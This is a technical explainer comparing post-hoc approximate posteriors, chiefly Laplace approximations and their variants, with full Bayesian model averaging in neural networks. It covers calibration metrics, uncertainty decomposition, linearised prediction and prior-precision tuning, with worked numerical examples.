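# Post-hoc approximate posteriors compared with full Bayesian model averaging in neural networks

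## What is a Bayesian model average, and what would it mean to match it?

A neural network uses adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them, to turn an input into a prediction. Ordinary training picks one setting of these weights and ignores others that fit the data about as well. A Bayesian neural network gives each setting a probability and averages the predictions from all settings in proportion to their probabilities. The result is called the Bayesian model average. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credit David MacKay and Radford Neal with developing the approach in the 1990s.

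Nobody can compute the average exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers approximate it. Some methods train the network several times or run a long sampling procedure. Post-hoc methods take less computation because they fit a simple distribution around the weights of an already trained network. Whether they lose anything important depends on what people want from the average, which varies.

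### From one trained network to an average over many

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training data, a set of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a weight setting after seeing the data:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,p(w)}{\int \prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\,p(w)\,dw}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the prior, which expresses how plausible each setting is before any data arrive; the usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero. The product is the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the labels actually observed. The result, $p(w\mid D)$, is the posterior. For a new input $x$, the Bayesian model average is

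$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Wilson and Izmailov (2020) note in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that this equation is uncontroversial, since it follows from the sum and product rules of probability. Researchers disagree about the choice of prior and approximation.

Ordinary training fits into the same frame. If the prior gives each weight a variance of $1/\lambda$, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

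$$-\log p(w\mid D)=-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

The sum is the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers. The squared term is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Minimising the two together therefore means searching for the weights with the highest posterior density. The result is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) network. The number $\lambda$ is the prior precision, so stronger weight decay corresponds to a narrower prior.

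The correspondence is looser in practice than in theory. Gradient descent finds a peak of the posterior, but not necessarily the highest one. Some common training techniques also prevent the loss from being interpreted as a likelihood. For this reason, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, left out random data augmentation and replaced batch normalisation, a rescaling step that makes the prediction for one training example depend on the others in its batch.

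Predicting with the MAP network amounts to replacing the posterior with a point mass. Wilson and Izmailov explain that this does no harm if the posterior is narrow or if all the plausible weight settings give about the same prediction. But the data usually leave the weights of a modern network badly underdetermined, and settings that fit the training set equally well can disagree on a new input. Adding another weight vector barely changes the average if it computes nearly the same function as one already included, even if the weights themselves are very different.

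### A worked example

Suppose the posterior puts equal weight on just three networks, A, B and C, and the problem has two classes. For some input, the networks assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20 to one class. The table shows each network's log loss in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the true class.

| Predictor | Probability of the class | Loss if the class is right | Loss if the class is wrong |
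|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Network B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Network C | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three | 0.71 | 0.34 | 1.25 |

If training had happened to stop at network A, the loss from a wrong prediction would have been 4.6 nats, compared with 1.25 for the average. When A is right, however, the average does worse than A. Because the logarithm is a concave function, averaging guarantees a loss no greater than the mean loss of its members, which here is 0.56 if the class is right and 2.61 if it is wrong.

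Izmailov and colleagues suggest that nearly every network drawn from a real posterior may be highly overconfident while the average of their predictions remains well calibrated. On some test images, their sampler alternated between networks that gave the true label a probability near 1 and networks that gave it a probability near 0.

### Why nobody computes the integral

Both integrals above run over every weight at once, so a grid with only ten values per weight would have $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points for a network with a million weights. The integrals also have no exact formula, because a network's output is a complicated nonlinear function of its weights and the posterior has many peaks, or modes.

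What remains is to average over a manageable number $M$ of networks:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,w_m)$$

The sum is easy to compute, and the hard part is finding good $w_m$. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that is exact in the limit of a long run, serves as the reference for the true posterior. Izmailov and colleagues report that HMC can need tens of thousands of training epochs (passes through the data) to produce a single sample on modern networks.

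The practical methods fall into a few families. Local posteriors, such as the Laplace approximation and SWAG, fit a Gaussian around one trained network and draw the $w_m$ from it. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starting weights and average their predictions. Monte Carlo samplers move through weight space, ideally visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

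### Missing data and noisy data

The figure of 0.71 in the example mixes two things. Some inputs are ambiguous in themselves, like a smudged digit that careful people would label differently; the literature calls this aleatoric uncertainty. Other inputs are clear enough, but the training data do not settle which of the plausible networks has them right, and this is epistemic uncertainty. The standard way to separate them, which Gillis and Trappenberg set out, uses entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

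$$H\big[p(y\mid x,D)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{w}\,H\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big]+\mathrm{MI}$$

The expectation is the average entropy of the individual networks and represents noise. The remainder, the mutual information (MI) between the label and the weights, measures how much the networks disagree. In the example, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.60 nats and the three networks have a mean entropy of 0.25, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.35. For a single MAP network, the disagreement term is zero on all inputs, even very unusual ones.

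Removing epistemic uncertainty requires the right data. Many texts define it as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove, which Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows cannot be right as it stands. The proof is a small construction with two kinds of input. All the training data are of the first kind, and their labels are fair coin flips. The label of the second kind equals a hidden bit, and examples of the first kind carry no information about it. Ten million more examples of the first kind leave the mutual information for the second at $\log 2$, while one label of the second kind reduces it to zero.

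Young also shows that if the members of an ensemble fit a fixed dataset exactly, the variance between them can come solely from their random starting weights, with a training hyperparameter setting its scale. In that case, disagreement between the networks is a poor substitute for disagreement under the posterior. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, arguing for dropping the aleatoric–epistemic split and deriving each measure of uncertainty from a concrete decision and its loss.

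### How to score a probability

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, in the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the shortfall by sorting $n$ test predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and comparing the accuracy of each bin with its mean confidence:

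$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

ECE is a popular but rather weak measure of calibration. Its value depends on the choice of bins, and a useless model can get a perfect score of zero by always predicting 0.5 when two classes are equally common. ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, so *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports a signed version without the absolute value, which is negative for a mostly overconfident model and positive for a mostly underconfident one.

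Log predictive density is the average of $\log p(y_i\mid x_i,D)$ over held-out examples. Higher is better, and its negative is the negative log-likelihood. In expectation, only the true conditional probabilities achieve the best possible value, so the score rewards predictions for being informative as well as calibrated, which makes it harder to game. It can worsen even as accuracy improves. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its negative log-likelihood got worse.

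The usual metric for out-of-distribution detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike the training data, is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The uncertainty score can be as simple as one minus the model's confidence in its top class.

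Temperature scaling is a simple way to improve calibration. It divides all of a network's logits (its raw outputs, before conversion to probabilities) by one number $T$, which the user chooses to maximise the likelihood of a validation set. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues found that this cut the ECE of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. Finding $T$ took a fraction of a second. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) adds that differences in overall confidence can mask other differences between models, and that temperature scaling removes them. A fair test of a post-hoc posterior therefore compares it with a temperature-scaled MAP network rather than an unscaled one.

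In the three-network example, a temperature of about 5 lowers network A's 0.99 to 0.71, exactly what the average gives. But the same temperature applies to every input, so where A, B and C all give 0.99, the average stays at 0.99 while the scaled network still drops to 0.71. A single temperature can correct the general level of confidence, but it can't capture which inputs the plausible networks disagree on. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore warn that a network calibrated this way can remain confidently wrong under distribution shift, when the test data differ from the training data.

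### Three senses of "match"

The strictest sense of matching is fidelity, which means that the method gives the same predictive distribution as the exact average. Izmailov and colleagues measure fidelity against HMC in two ways. Agreement is the share of test inputs for which both methods give the same class the highest probability. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over inputs. The two measures can diverge. For example, network A agrees with the three-network average on the top class, but its total variation from that average is 0.28. Wilson and Izmailov argue that a method can compute the average well without representing the posterior accurately in weight space, provided it covers the regions that contribute most to the integral.

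A second sense is predictive quality, meaning equally good scores on held-out data. Izmailov and colleagues caution against treating such scores as evidence of fidelity to the exact average. Temperature scaling can improve them with no posterior at all. Fidelity doesn't guarantee better scores either. When they tested on artificially corrupted images, their HMC reference classified 71% correctly and a deep ensemble 77%. The exact average is the best available prediction only if the prior and the likelihood describe where the data come from. If they don't, a method can predict better by departing from the exact average. The Gaussian priors in that test were not chosen with corrupted images in mind.

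The last sense is usefulness for decisions, and different decisions require different information. Abstaining, for instance by passing a doubtful scan to a doctor, requires only a good probability for that scan. Choosing which example to label next also requires knowing how much the networks disagree. Two images can both get an average probability of 0.5, one because all three networks give 0.5 and the other because they give 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01. The images are equivalent for abstention, but labeling the first would leave the posterior unchanged, while labeling the second would nearly rule out one of the networks.

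*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to show that identical predictions for one flip can go with different predictions for two. One coin is known to be fair. The other either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. Both give 50:50 for a single flip. For two flips, the fair coin gives equal probability to all four outcomes, whereas the other can only produce two heads or two tails. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should therefore try the unknown coin first and keep it if it lands heads, a strategy that single-flip predictions can't reveal.

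A model average differs from a single network in the same way. Suppose networks A, B and C give the same probabilities, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20, for a second, similar input. The average gives a 21% chance that neither input belongs to the class, because network C may be the right one. A temperature-scaled network that gives 0.71 for each input gives only an 8% chance, because its two predictions are independent.

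To test whether this matters, Osband and colleagues generated random two-class problems from small neural networks and scored each method on one label at a time and on ten labels jointly. On single labels, the tuned methods performed almost equally well, with losses between 0.122 and 0.130. On ten labels, a deep ensemble's loss of 1.356 was only slightly better than a plain network's 1.367, while a stochastic-gradient sampler reached 0.947. The setting favours faithful inference because the data come from a known random process, and the inputs had only two dimensions. The benchmark did not include the Laplace approximation or SWAG.

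Osband and colleagues then had the methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. They left out the sampler because it was too slow. The reward lost over 50,000 steps correlated strongly with the quality of the joint predictions, but not significantly with the quality of the single predictions. The follow-up study *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) also found, on real datasets, only minor differences between methods on single labels but extreme differences on joint predictions.

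## How does the Laplace approximation add a posterior to a trained network?

The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP weights and sets its spread from the curvature of the training loss. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the underlying method for approximating integrals in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) surveys the modern variants and provides a software library for them.

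### From the loss to a Gaussian

Write $L(w)$ for the training loss including weight decay, which is the negative log posterior up to a constant. The posterior is therefore proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$. Near the MAP weights $\hat w$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w)\approx L(\hat w)+\tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^\top A\,(w-\hat w),\qquad A=\nabla^2 L(\hat w)$$

There is no first-order term because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The matrix $A$ of second derivatives is the Hessian. Exponentiating the negative of a quadratic produces a Gaussian, so

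$$p(w\mid D)\approx \mathcal N\big(w;\ \hat w,\ A^{-1}\big),\qquad A=H+\lambda I$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the cross-entropy alone and $\lambda$ is the prior precision. In directions where the loss rises steeply, small moves spoil the fit and the Gaussian is narrow. In flat directions it is wide.

Suppose a binary classifier has a single uncertain weight, which training has set to 1.5. If the data contribute a curvature of 4 and the prior a precision of 1, the posterior precision is 5, so the variance is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.45.

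The derivation uses only the neighbourhood of $\hat w$, so the Gaussian contains no information about other modes. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) note in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* that no general theory guarantees that the Gaussian accurately approximates the whole posterior of an overparameterised network. They treat it as a description of uncertainty around one solution.

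### Replacing the Hessian

Training a deep network rarely stops at an exact minimum, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions, where the Hessian would imply a negative variance. Most implementations therefore use the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix instead of the Hessian.

Let $f(x,w)$ be the network's logits and $J(x)$ its Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights at $\hat w$. By the chain rule, the curvature of the loss on one example has two parts:

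$$\nabla^2\big[-\log p(y\mid f)\big]=J^\top\Lambda J-\sum_c r_c\,\nabla^2 f_c$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, and $r_c$ is the residual for class $c$, the difference between the label and the predicted probability. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first part and drops the second:

$$G=\sum_i J(x_i)^\top\Lambda_i\,J(x_i)$$

This matrix never has negative curvature, and computing it requires no second derivatives of the network.

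For a binary classifier, $\Lambda$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Examples with predicted probabilities near 0 or 1 therefore add little curvature. In the one-weight example, a training input with feature value 1 has a predicted probability of 0.82 and adds 0.15 to the curvature, so about 27 such inputs would supply the curvature of 4.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) explain in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* that dropping the second part is exact if the residuals are all zero or the network is linear in its weights. Zero residuals are unrealistic and would suggest overfitting, because the network would have to fit every label perfectly. Immer and colleagues therefore argue that anyone who uses the Gauss-Newton matrix has in effect replaced the network with a linear approximation, which matters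 a great deal for prediction.

### Making the matrix small enough

A network with a million weights has a Gauss-Newton matrix with $10^{12}$ entries, and the time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so some further simplification is necessary.

The crudest option keeps only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which treats the weights as independent. Suppose two weights affect the training outputs only through their sum, and the data add 100 to every entry of their 2×2 curvature matrix. With a prior precision of 1, the difference between the weights has a posterior variance of 2, the same as under the prior, because the data don't constrain it. The diagonal approximation gives a variance of about 0.02, which is about a hundred times too small.

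Kronecker factors are a compromise. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its own block of the matrix still has $10^{12}$ entries. The Kronecker approximation writes the block as

$$G_\ell\approx Q_\ell\otimes W_\ell$$

where $Q_\ell$ summarises how the layer's inputs vary together and $W_\ell$ summarises the curvature on the output side. Each factor is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, so two million numbers replace a trillion. The symbol $\otimes$ means that every entry of one matrix multiplies the whole of the other. Inverting the product only requires inverting the two factors. The approximation keeps many correlations within a layer and ignores those between layers.

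Last-layer Laplace holds all the earlier layers fixed and applies the approximation only to the final linear layer. The earlier layers turn an input into features $\phi(x)$, and the logits are linear in the final layer's weights. Daxberger and colleagues note that the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix coincide in this case, and they made the last-layer version the default in their library. Its weakness is that it treats the features as certain, so two very different inputs that produce the same features must get the same uncertainty.

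### Why sampled weights can predict badly

A straightforward way to predict is to draw weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each draw and average the results, but this can be very inaccurate with a Gauss-Newton posterior. Immer and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their MAP network classified 80.9% of test images correctly, while the average over sampled networks was correct on only 21.7%.

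They traced the problem in a model with only two weights, $5\tanh(wx+b)$, trained on points whose label switches from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. A long HMC run showed that the true posterior for the slope $w$ is lopsided and contains only positive slopes, since a negative slope would reverse every label. The Gaussian is symmetric, so it also gives some probability to negative slopes, and a network drawn with a negative slope predicts the opposite of what the data show.

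Large networks have far more room for such errors. Suppose that moving the weights in some direction $v$ leaves every training output unchanged to first order. Then $Gv=0$, so

$$(G+\lambda I)\,v=\lambda v$$

and the variance along $v$ is $1/\lambda$. In other words, the posterior covariance equals the prior covariance in directions that the data leave free, as Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, derive. A network with a million weights and ten outputs, trained on 5,000 examples, has at least 950,000 such directions. If the prior standard deviation is 0.1, a typical sample lies almost 100 units from the MAP weights. Over that distance, a direction that was harmless to first order need not stay harmless.

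Immer and colleagues repair this by predicting with the linear model that the Gauss-Newton matrix already assumes:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,\hat w)+J(x)(w-\hat w)$$

The function is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. Moving the weights any distance along a free direction now leaves the training outputs unchanged. Because a linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, the logits are Gaussian with mean $f(x,\hat w)$ and covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance. We can compute both without sampling weights.

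With the same posterior, the linearised predictions were right on 81.4% of the CIFAR-10 images. This is strong evidence that the mismatch between posterior and predictor caused most of the loss of accuracy. An earlier Kronecker-factored method by Hippolyt Ritter and colleagues reached 80.8% despite sampling from the full nonlinear network, because its posterior is too narrow and the samples stay close to the MAP network. The method adds the prior by putting $\sqrt\lambda$ on the diagonal of each factor. Multiplying out the factors gives the intended $Q\otimes W+\lambda I$ plus two extra positive terms, which narrow the posterior.

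Even with linearisation, the Kronecker-factored version had an expected calibration error of 8.4% on CIFAR-10, worse than the MAP network's 6.6%. Immer and colleagues also computed the same linear model in an equivalent form, as a Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions rather than weights. This avoids the Kronecker approximation, but they had to use a subset of 3,200 training images. The calibration error was 1.7%. They attribute the difference to the correlations that the Kronecker factors leave out.

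### A temperature for each input

For a binary classifier the linearised average has a simple approximate formula. Let the logit $a$ have mean $m$ and variance $v$. The predicted probability is

$$p=\int \sigma(a)\,\mathcal N(a;m,v)\,da$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. The integral has no exact formula. It would have one if $\sigma$ were $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and the two have nearly the same S shape. Stretching $\Phi$ so that both have slope 1/4 at zero gives

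$$\sigma(a)\approx\Phi\big(\sqrt{\pi/8}\;a\big)$$

Now $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable $Z$ falls below $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a$. Averaging over $a$ gives the probability that $Z-\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a$ is negative. That difference is Gaussian, with mean $-\sqrt{\pi/8}\,m$ and variance $1+\pi v/8$. The average is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\pi/8}\;m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

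where the last step swaps the logistic function back in. This is the probit formula.

The formula has the same form as temperature scaling, but its temperature, $T(x)=\sqrt{1+\pi v(x)/8}$, depends on the input and grows as the posterior becomes less certain about the logit. In the one-weight example, an input with feature value $\phi$ has a logit of $1.5\phi$ with variance $0.2\phi^2$:

| Feature value | MAP logit | Logit variance | Temperature | MAP confidence | Laplace confidence |
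|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| 10 | 15 | 20 | 2.98 | nearly 1 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 150 | 2,000 | 28.0 | nearly 1 | 0.995 |

The probit formula treats each input separately. For joint predictions, a user can sample the logits for several inputs together, because the posterior also determines how those logits covary.

### Why the predicted label stays the same

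The temperature is positive, so dividing a logit by it cannot change the logit's sign, and the Laplace prediction exceeds 0.5 exactly when the MAP prediction does. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, present this invariance as an advantage, since adding the posterior cannot make a good classifier less accurate. The exact average, computed without the probit formula, also falls on the same side of 0.5 as $\sigma(m)$, because the logistic curve is symmetric about 0.5 and the Gaussian is symmetric about $m$.

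The same property rules out any gain in accuracy. Suppose three independently trained networks assign a class probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.20. Their average is 0.35, which reverses the first network's prediction and corrects it if it was wrong. A linearised Laplace approximation around the first network can lower its 0.55 towards 0.50 but never below. Sampling from the original nonlinear network can change labels, though the CIFAR-10 result above shows that the changes may well reduce accuracy.

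With three or more classes, averaging over the posterior can change the predicted label. Suppose the mean logits are 0.5, 0 and 0, so that the MAP network assigns the first class the highest probability, 0.45. Suppose also that the second logit has a variance of 100 and the other two have none. The second logit exceeds both of the others in nearly half of the draws, so the average probability of the second class rises to about 0.46, while that of the first falls to about 0.34. The label changes because one logit is much more uncertain than the rest. If all the logits have the same variance and every pair is equally correlated, averaging preserves the order of the classes.

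The changes seem small in practice. In experiments by Immer and colleagues, linearised Laplace improved accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.9 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. When there are many classes, users also have to choose how to average the softmax function, which turns several logits into probabilities. Daxberger and colleagues list three options: sampling logits, applying a probit correction to each logit separately, and the Laplace bridge, which replaces the distribution over class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution.

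### Confidence far from the training data

The last rows of the table illustrate a more general result that Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so these networks are piecewise linear. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers $\delta$, it eventually stays within one linear piece, where the logit grows in proportion to $\delta$. The network's confidence therefore approaches 1 for almost any starting input, even when the scaled input is meaningless.

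A Gaussian over the weights changes the limit. The standard deviation of the logit also grows in proportion to $\delta$, so the ratio of the logit to its temperature levels off. For the last-layer version, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the limiting confidence is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\hat w\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\hat w$ now contains the last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the posterior in any direction. They proved a similar bound for Gaussians over all the weights. In the one-weight example the bound is $\sigma(1.5/\sqrt{0.0785})$, or about 0.995, and no feature value can push the confidence past it.

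A limit of 0.995 does little to prevent overconfidence. The theorem guarantees only that the limit is below 1, not that it is close to 0.5. For larger models the bound can be useless. If 512 last-layer weights of size 0.1 have a posterior variance of 0.001 in their best-determined direction, the formula gives $\sigma(114)$, which rounds to 1 in double precision. The actual confidence may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

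The precise value also depends on the probit formula. As the feature value grows, $\sigma(w\phi)$ approaches 1 for every positive $w$ and 0 for every negative $w$. The exact average over the Gaussian therefore approaches the probability that the weight is positive, which is 0.9996 in the example.

Finally, the theorem covers only two-class problems and inputs moved far away along a straight line. It does not cover a photograph of an unfamiliar animal, whose pixel values lie well within the normal range. Kristiadi and colleagues tested networks with more than two classes on noise images multiplied by 2,000. For a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, last-layer Laplace cut the mean confidence on the noise from 98.7% to 17.4%. For a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, mean confidence stayed at 99.9% with last-layer Laplace, but the Kronecker-factored version over all layers cut it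 to 55.6%.

The follow-up paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) gives a stronger guarantee that predictions become maximally uncertain far from the data. In a network with finitely many features, the logit variance grows only with the square of the distance from the data, so confidence levels off instead of continuing to fall. The paper adds infinitely many ReLU features through a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which makes the temperature grow faster than the logit. The extension works on an already trained network and leaves predictions near the data unaffected.

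### Choosing the prior precision

People usually tune the prior precision $\lambda$ again after training, without changing the weights, although in principle the weight decay used in training already sets it. Daxberger and colleagues report that retuning typically helps, and tuning after training is the only option for someone who downloads a network without its training settings. It takes little compute because $G$ stays the same and only the added $\lambda I$ changes. But it weakens the Bayesian interpretation, because the old weights are generally not the MAP weights under the new prior.

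One way to choose $\lambda$ is to maximise the log predictive density on a validation set. Another is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels after averaging over the prior, which requires no validation data. The Laplace approximation supplies an estimate of it:

$$\log p(D)\approx\log p(D\mid\hat w)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat w\rVert^2-\frac12\sum_j\log\!\left(1+\frac{h_j}{\lambda}\right)$$

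where the $h_j$ are the curvatures that the data contribute in the principal directions of $H$ or $G$. The middle term favours a wide prior if the trained weights are large. The last term penalises a prior much wider than the posterior. The two balance when

$$\lambda\lVert\hat w\rVert^2=\sum_j\frac{h_j}{h_j+\lambda}$$

The right-hand side counts the directions that the data determine. Each direction contributes almost 1 if its curvature far exceeds $\lambda$ and 0 if the data don't constrain it. In the one-weight example, with a curvature of 4 and a weight of 1.5, solving for $\lambda$ gives about 0.4.

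Now add a second weight whose feature was zero on every training example. The data contribute no curvature, so weight decay leaves the weight at 0, and its posterior variance is $1/\lambda$. The MAP network gives a confidence of 0.953 to an ordinary input with features (2, 0) and also to an unusual one with features (2, 2). The Laplace confidence depends on $\lambda$:

| Prior precision | Ordinary input (2, 0) | Unusual input (2, 2) |
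|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.945 | 0.935 |
| 1 | 0.932 | 0.854 |
| 0.4 | 0.929 | 0.787 |
| 0.1 | 0.928 | 0.674 |

When $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the prediction for the ordinary input barely changes, but the prediction for the unusual input drops by 18 percentage points. Validation scores on ordinary inputs would barely differ between these settings. The marginal likelihood selects 0.4, but the free weight contributes nothing to either side of the equation. The method infers the uncertainty in the free weight from the size of the weight in use, assuming that both share a prior, and this assumption cannot be checked against the data.

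Bayesian networks themselves have this property, as does the Gaussian approximation. Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million samples from the posteriors of small networks and found that the distributions of individual weights came to resemble the prior as the networks grew. The weights remained strongly correlated, so the posterior as a whole had not simply reverted to the prior.

To control uncertainty far from the data, Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance by rewarding both good predictions on validation images and high uncertainty on random noise. On a task with two easily confused MNIST digits, mean confidence fell from 100% to 67.5% on scaled noise, but it also fell from 99.9% to 79.4% on ordinary test digits. The predicted labels cannot have changed, and classifiers rarely get such digits wrong, so the network had probably become badly underconfident on the test digits.

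### Choosing which weights to treat as uncertain

Last-layer Laplace is a special case of subnetwork Laplace, which treats a chosen subset of the weights as uncertain and fixes the rest at their MAP values. Raha and colleagues analysed the predictive variance averaged over inputs like the training data, in an idealised limit. They proved that this average is never larger under subnetwork Laplace than under the full linearised Laplace approximation, and that adding weights to the subset never widens the gap.

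The reason is that fixing a weight treats its value as known. In the earlier example, two weights affect the training outputs only through their sum. When both are uncertain, the first has a posterior variance of 0.50, because the second can compensate for its changes. Fixing the second reduces the variance of the first to 0.01. This barely changes the variance of predictions that depend on the sum, but it makes the variance of a prediction that depends on the first weight alone fifty times too small.

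Which weights should the subset contain? An earlier rule picks those with the smallest diagonal curvature, since they have the largest variance when considered separately. Raha and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, picking the weights with the largest average squared gradient, meaning those that most affect the output. Their reasoning is easiest to follow if the weights are independent. In a regression with $N$ examples and unit noise, a weight with average squared gradient $s$ contributes

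$$\frac{s}{Ns+\lambda}$$

to the predictive variance, which always increases with $s$. Take 1,000 examples and a prior precision of 1. A weight with $s=0.01$ has a posterior variance of 0.09 and contributes 0.0009. A weight with $s=0.00001$ has a much larger variance, 0.99, but contributes only 0.00001, because changing it does almost nothing to the output.

They prove that, with probability approaching 1 as the data grow, the gradient rule picks the best subset of a given size and the diagonal rule picks the worst. The proof assumes equal prior variances, some technical conditions, and a matrix of average gradient products that is the sum of a diagonal part and a part that is the same for all weights. A second theorem gives a weaker ranking when the off-diagonal entries are small. For stronger interactions, they offer a greedy version that starts with twice as many weights as needed and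 accounts for their correlations as it selects among them.

In experiments on a regression network with 98,801 weights and an image classifier with 1.7 million, both new rules came closer to the full linearised Laplace approximation than the diagonal rule did. At similar subset sizes, they matched or beat last-layer Laplace. They also lost less reward in a decision problem where under 10% of possible situations offered high rewards.

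The optimality result covers only inputs from the training distribution. Suppose that, for an unfamiliar input, the two weights above each have a squared gradient of 1. The weight that the gradient rule would discard then contributes 0.99 to the variance, and the one it would keep contributes 0.09. A subset that best reproduces uncertainty on familiar inputs can therefore miss most of the uncertainty under distribution shift.

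One can keep a few directions in weight space instead of individual weights. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, keep the directions with the highest Gauss-Newton curvature and sample from the original nonlinear network. The data determine these directions best, so they have the least posterior variance. On a simple curve-fitting problem with 50 data points, the method needed 31 directions for its 90% intervals to cover 90% of held-out points. With 1,000 data points it needed 43, and the predictions deteriorated. Linearising the network restored the mean prediction, but even with 50 directions the nominal 95% intervals covered only about 40% of the points.

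Their remedy is to divide the summed loss by the number of examples before computing the posterior. Two directions were then enough with either amount of data. But this gives a thousand data points the combined weight of one, so the result no longer approximates the standard posterior, which narrows as data is added. The extra spread can also make outputs worse. In a network that generates chemical formulas one symbol at a time, the unmodified model produced 8,692 valid molecules in 10,000 outputs. Sampling three directions under the standard posterior produced 8,732, while doing so under the rescaled posterior produced only 4,435.

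### Following the curve, or skipping the weights

Linearising the network makes the Gaussian usable but does not correct its shape. The low-loss regions of a neural network often form curved valleys, whereas a Gaussian is symmetric about a point. Riemannian Laplace methods try to follow these valleys by using a measure of distance that accounts for the shape of the loss, which bends the samples back towards low-loss regions.

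Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, propose a more direct method, MetricBNN. It starts several copies of the network at the MAP weights and gives each a random direction. Each copy repeatedly takes a small step in its direction, followed by a few steps of gradient descent that return it to the floor of the loss valley. An autoencoder then learns coordinates in which these curved paths become straight, so new weights can be sampled quickly along them.

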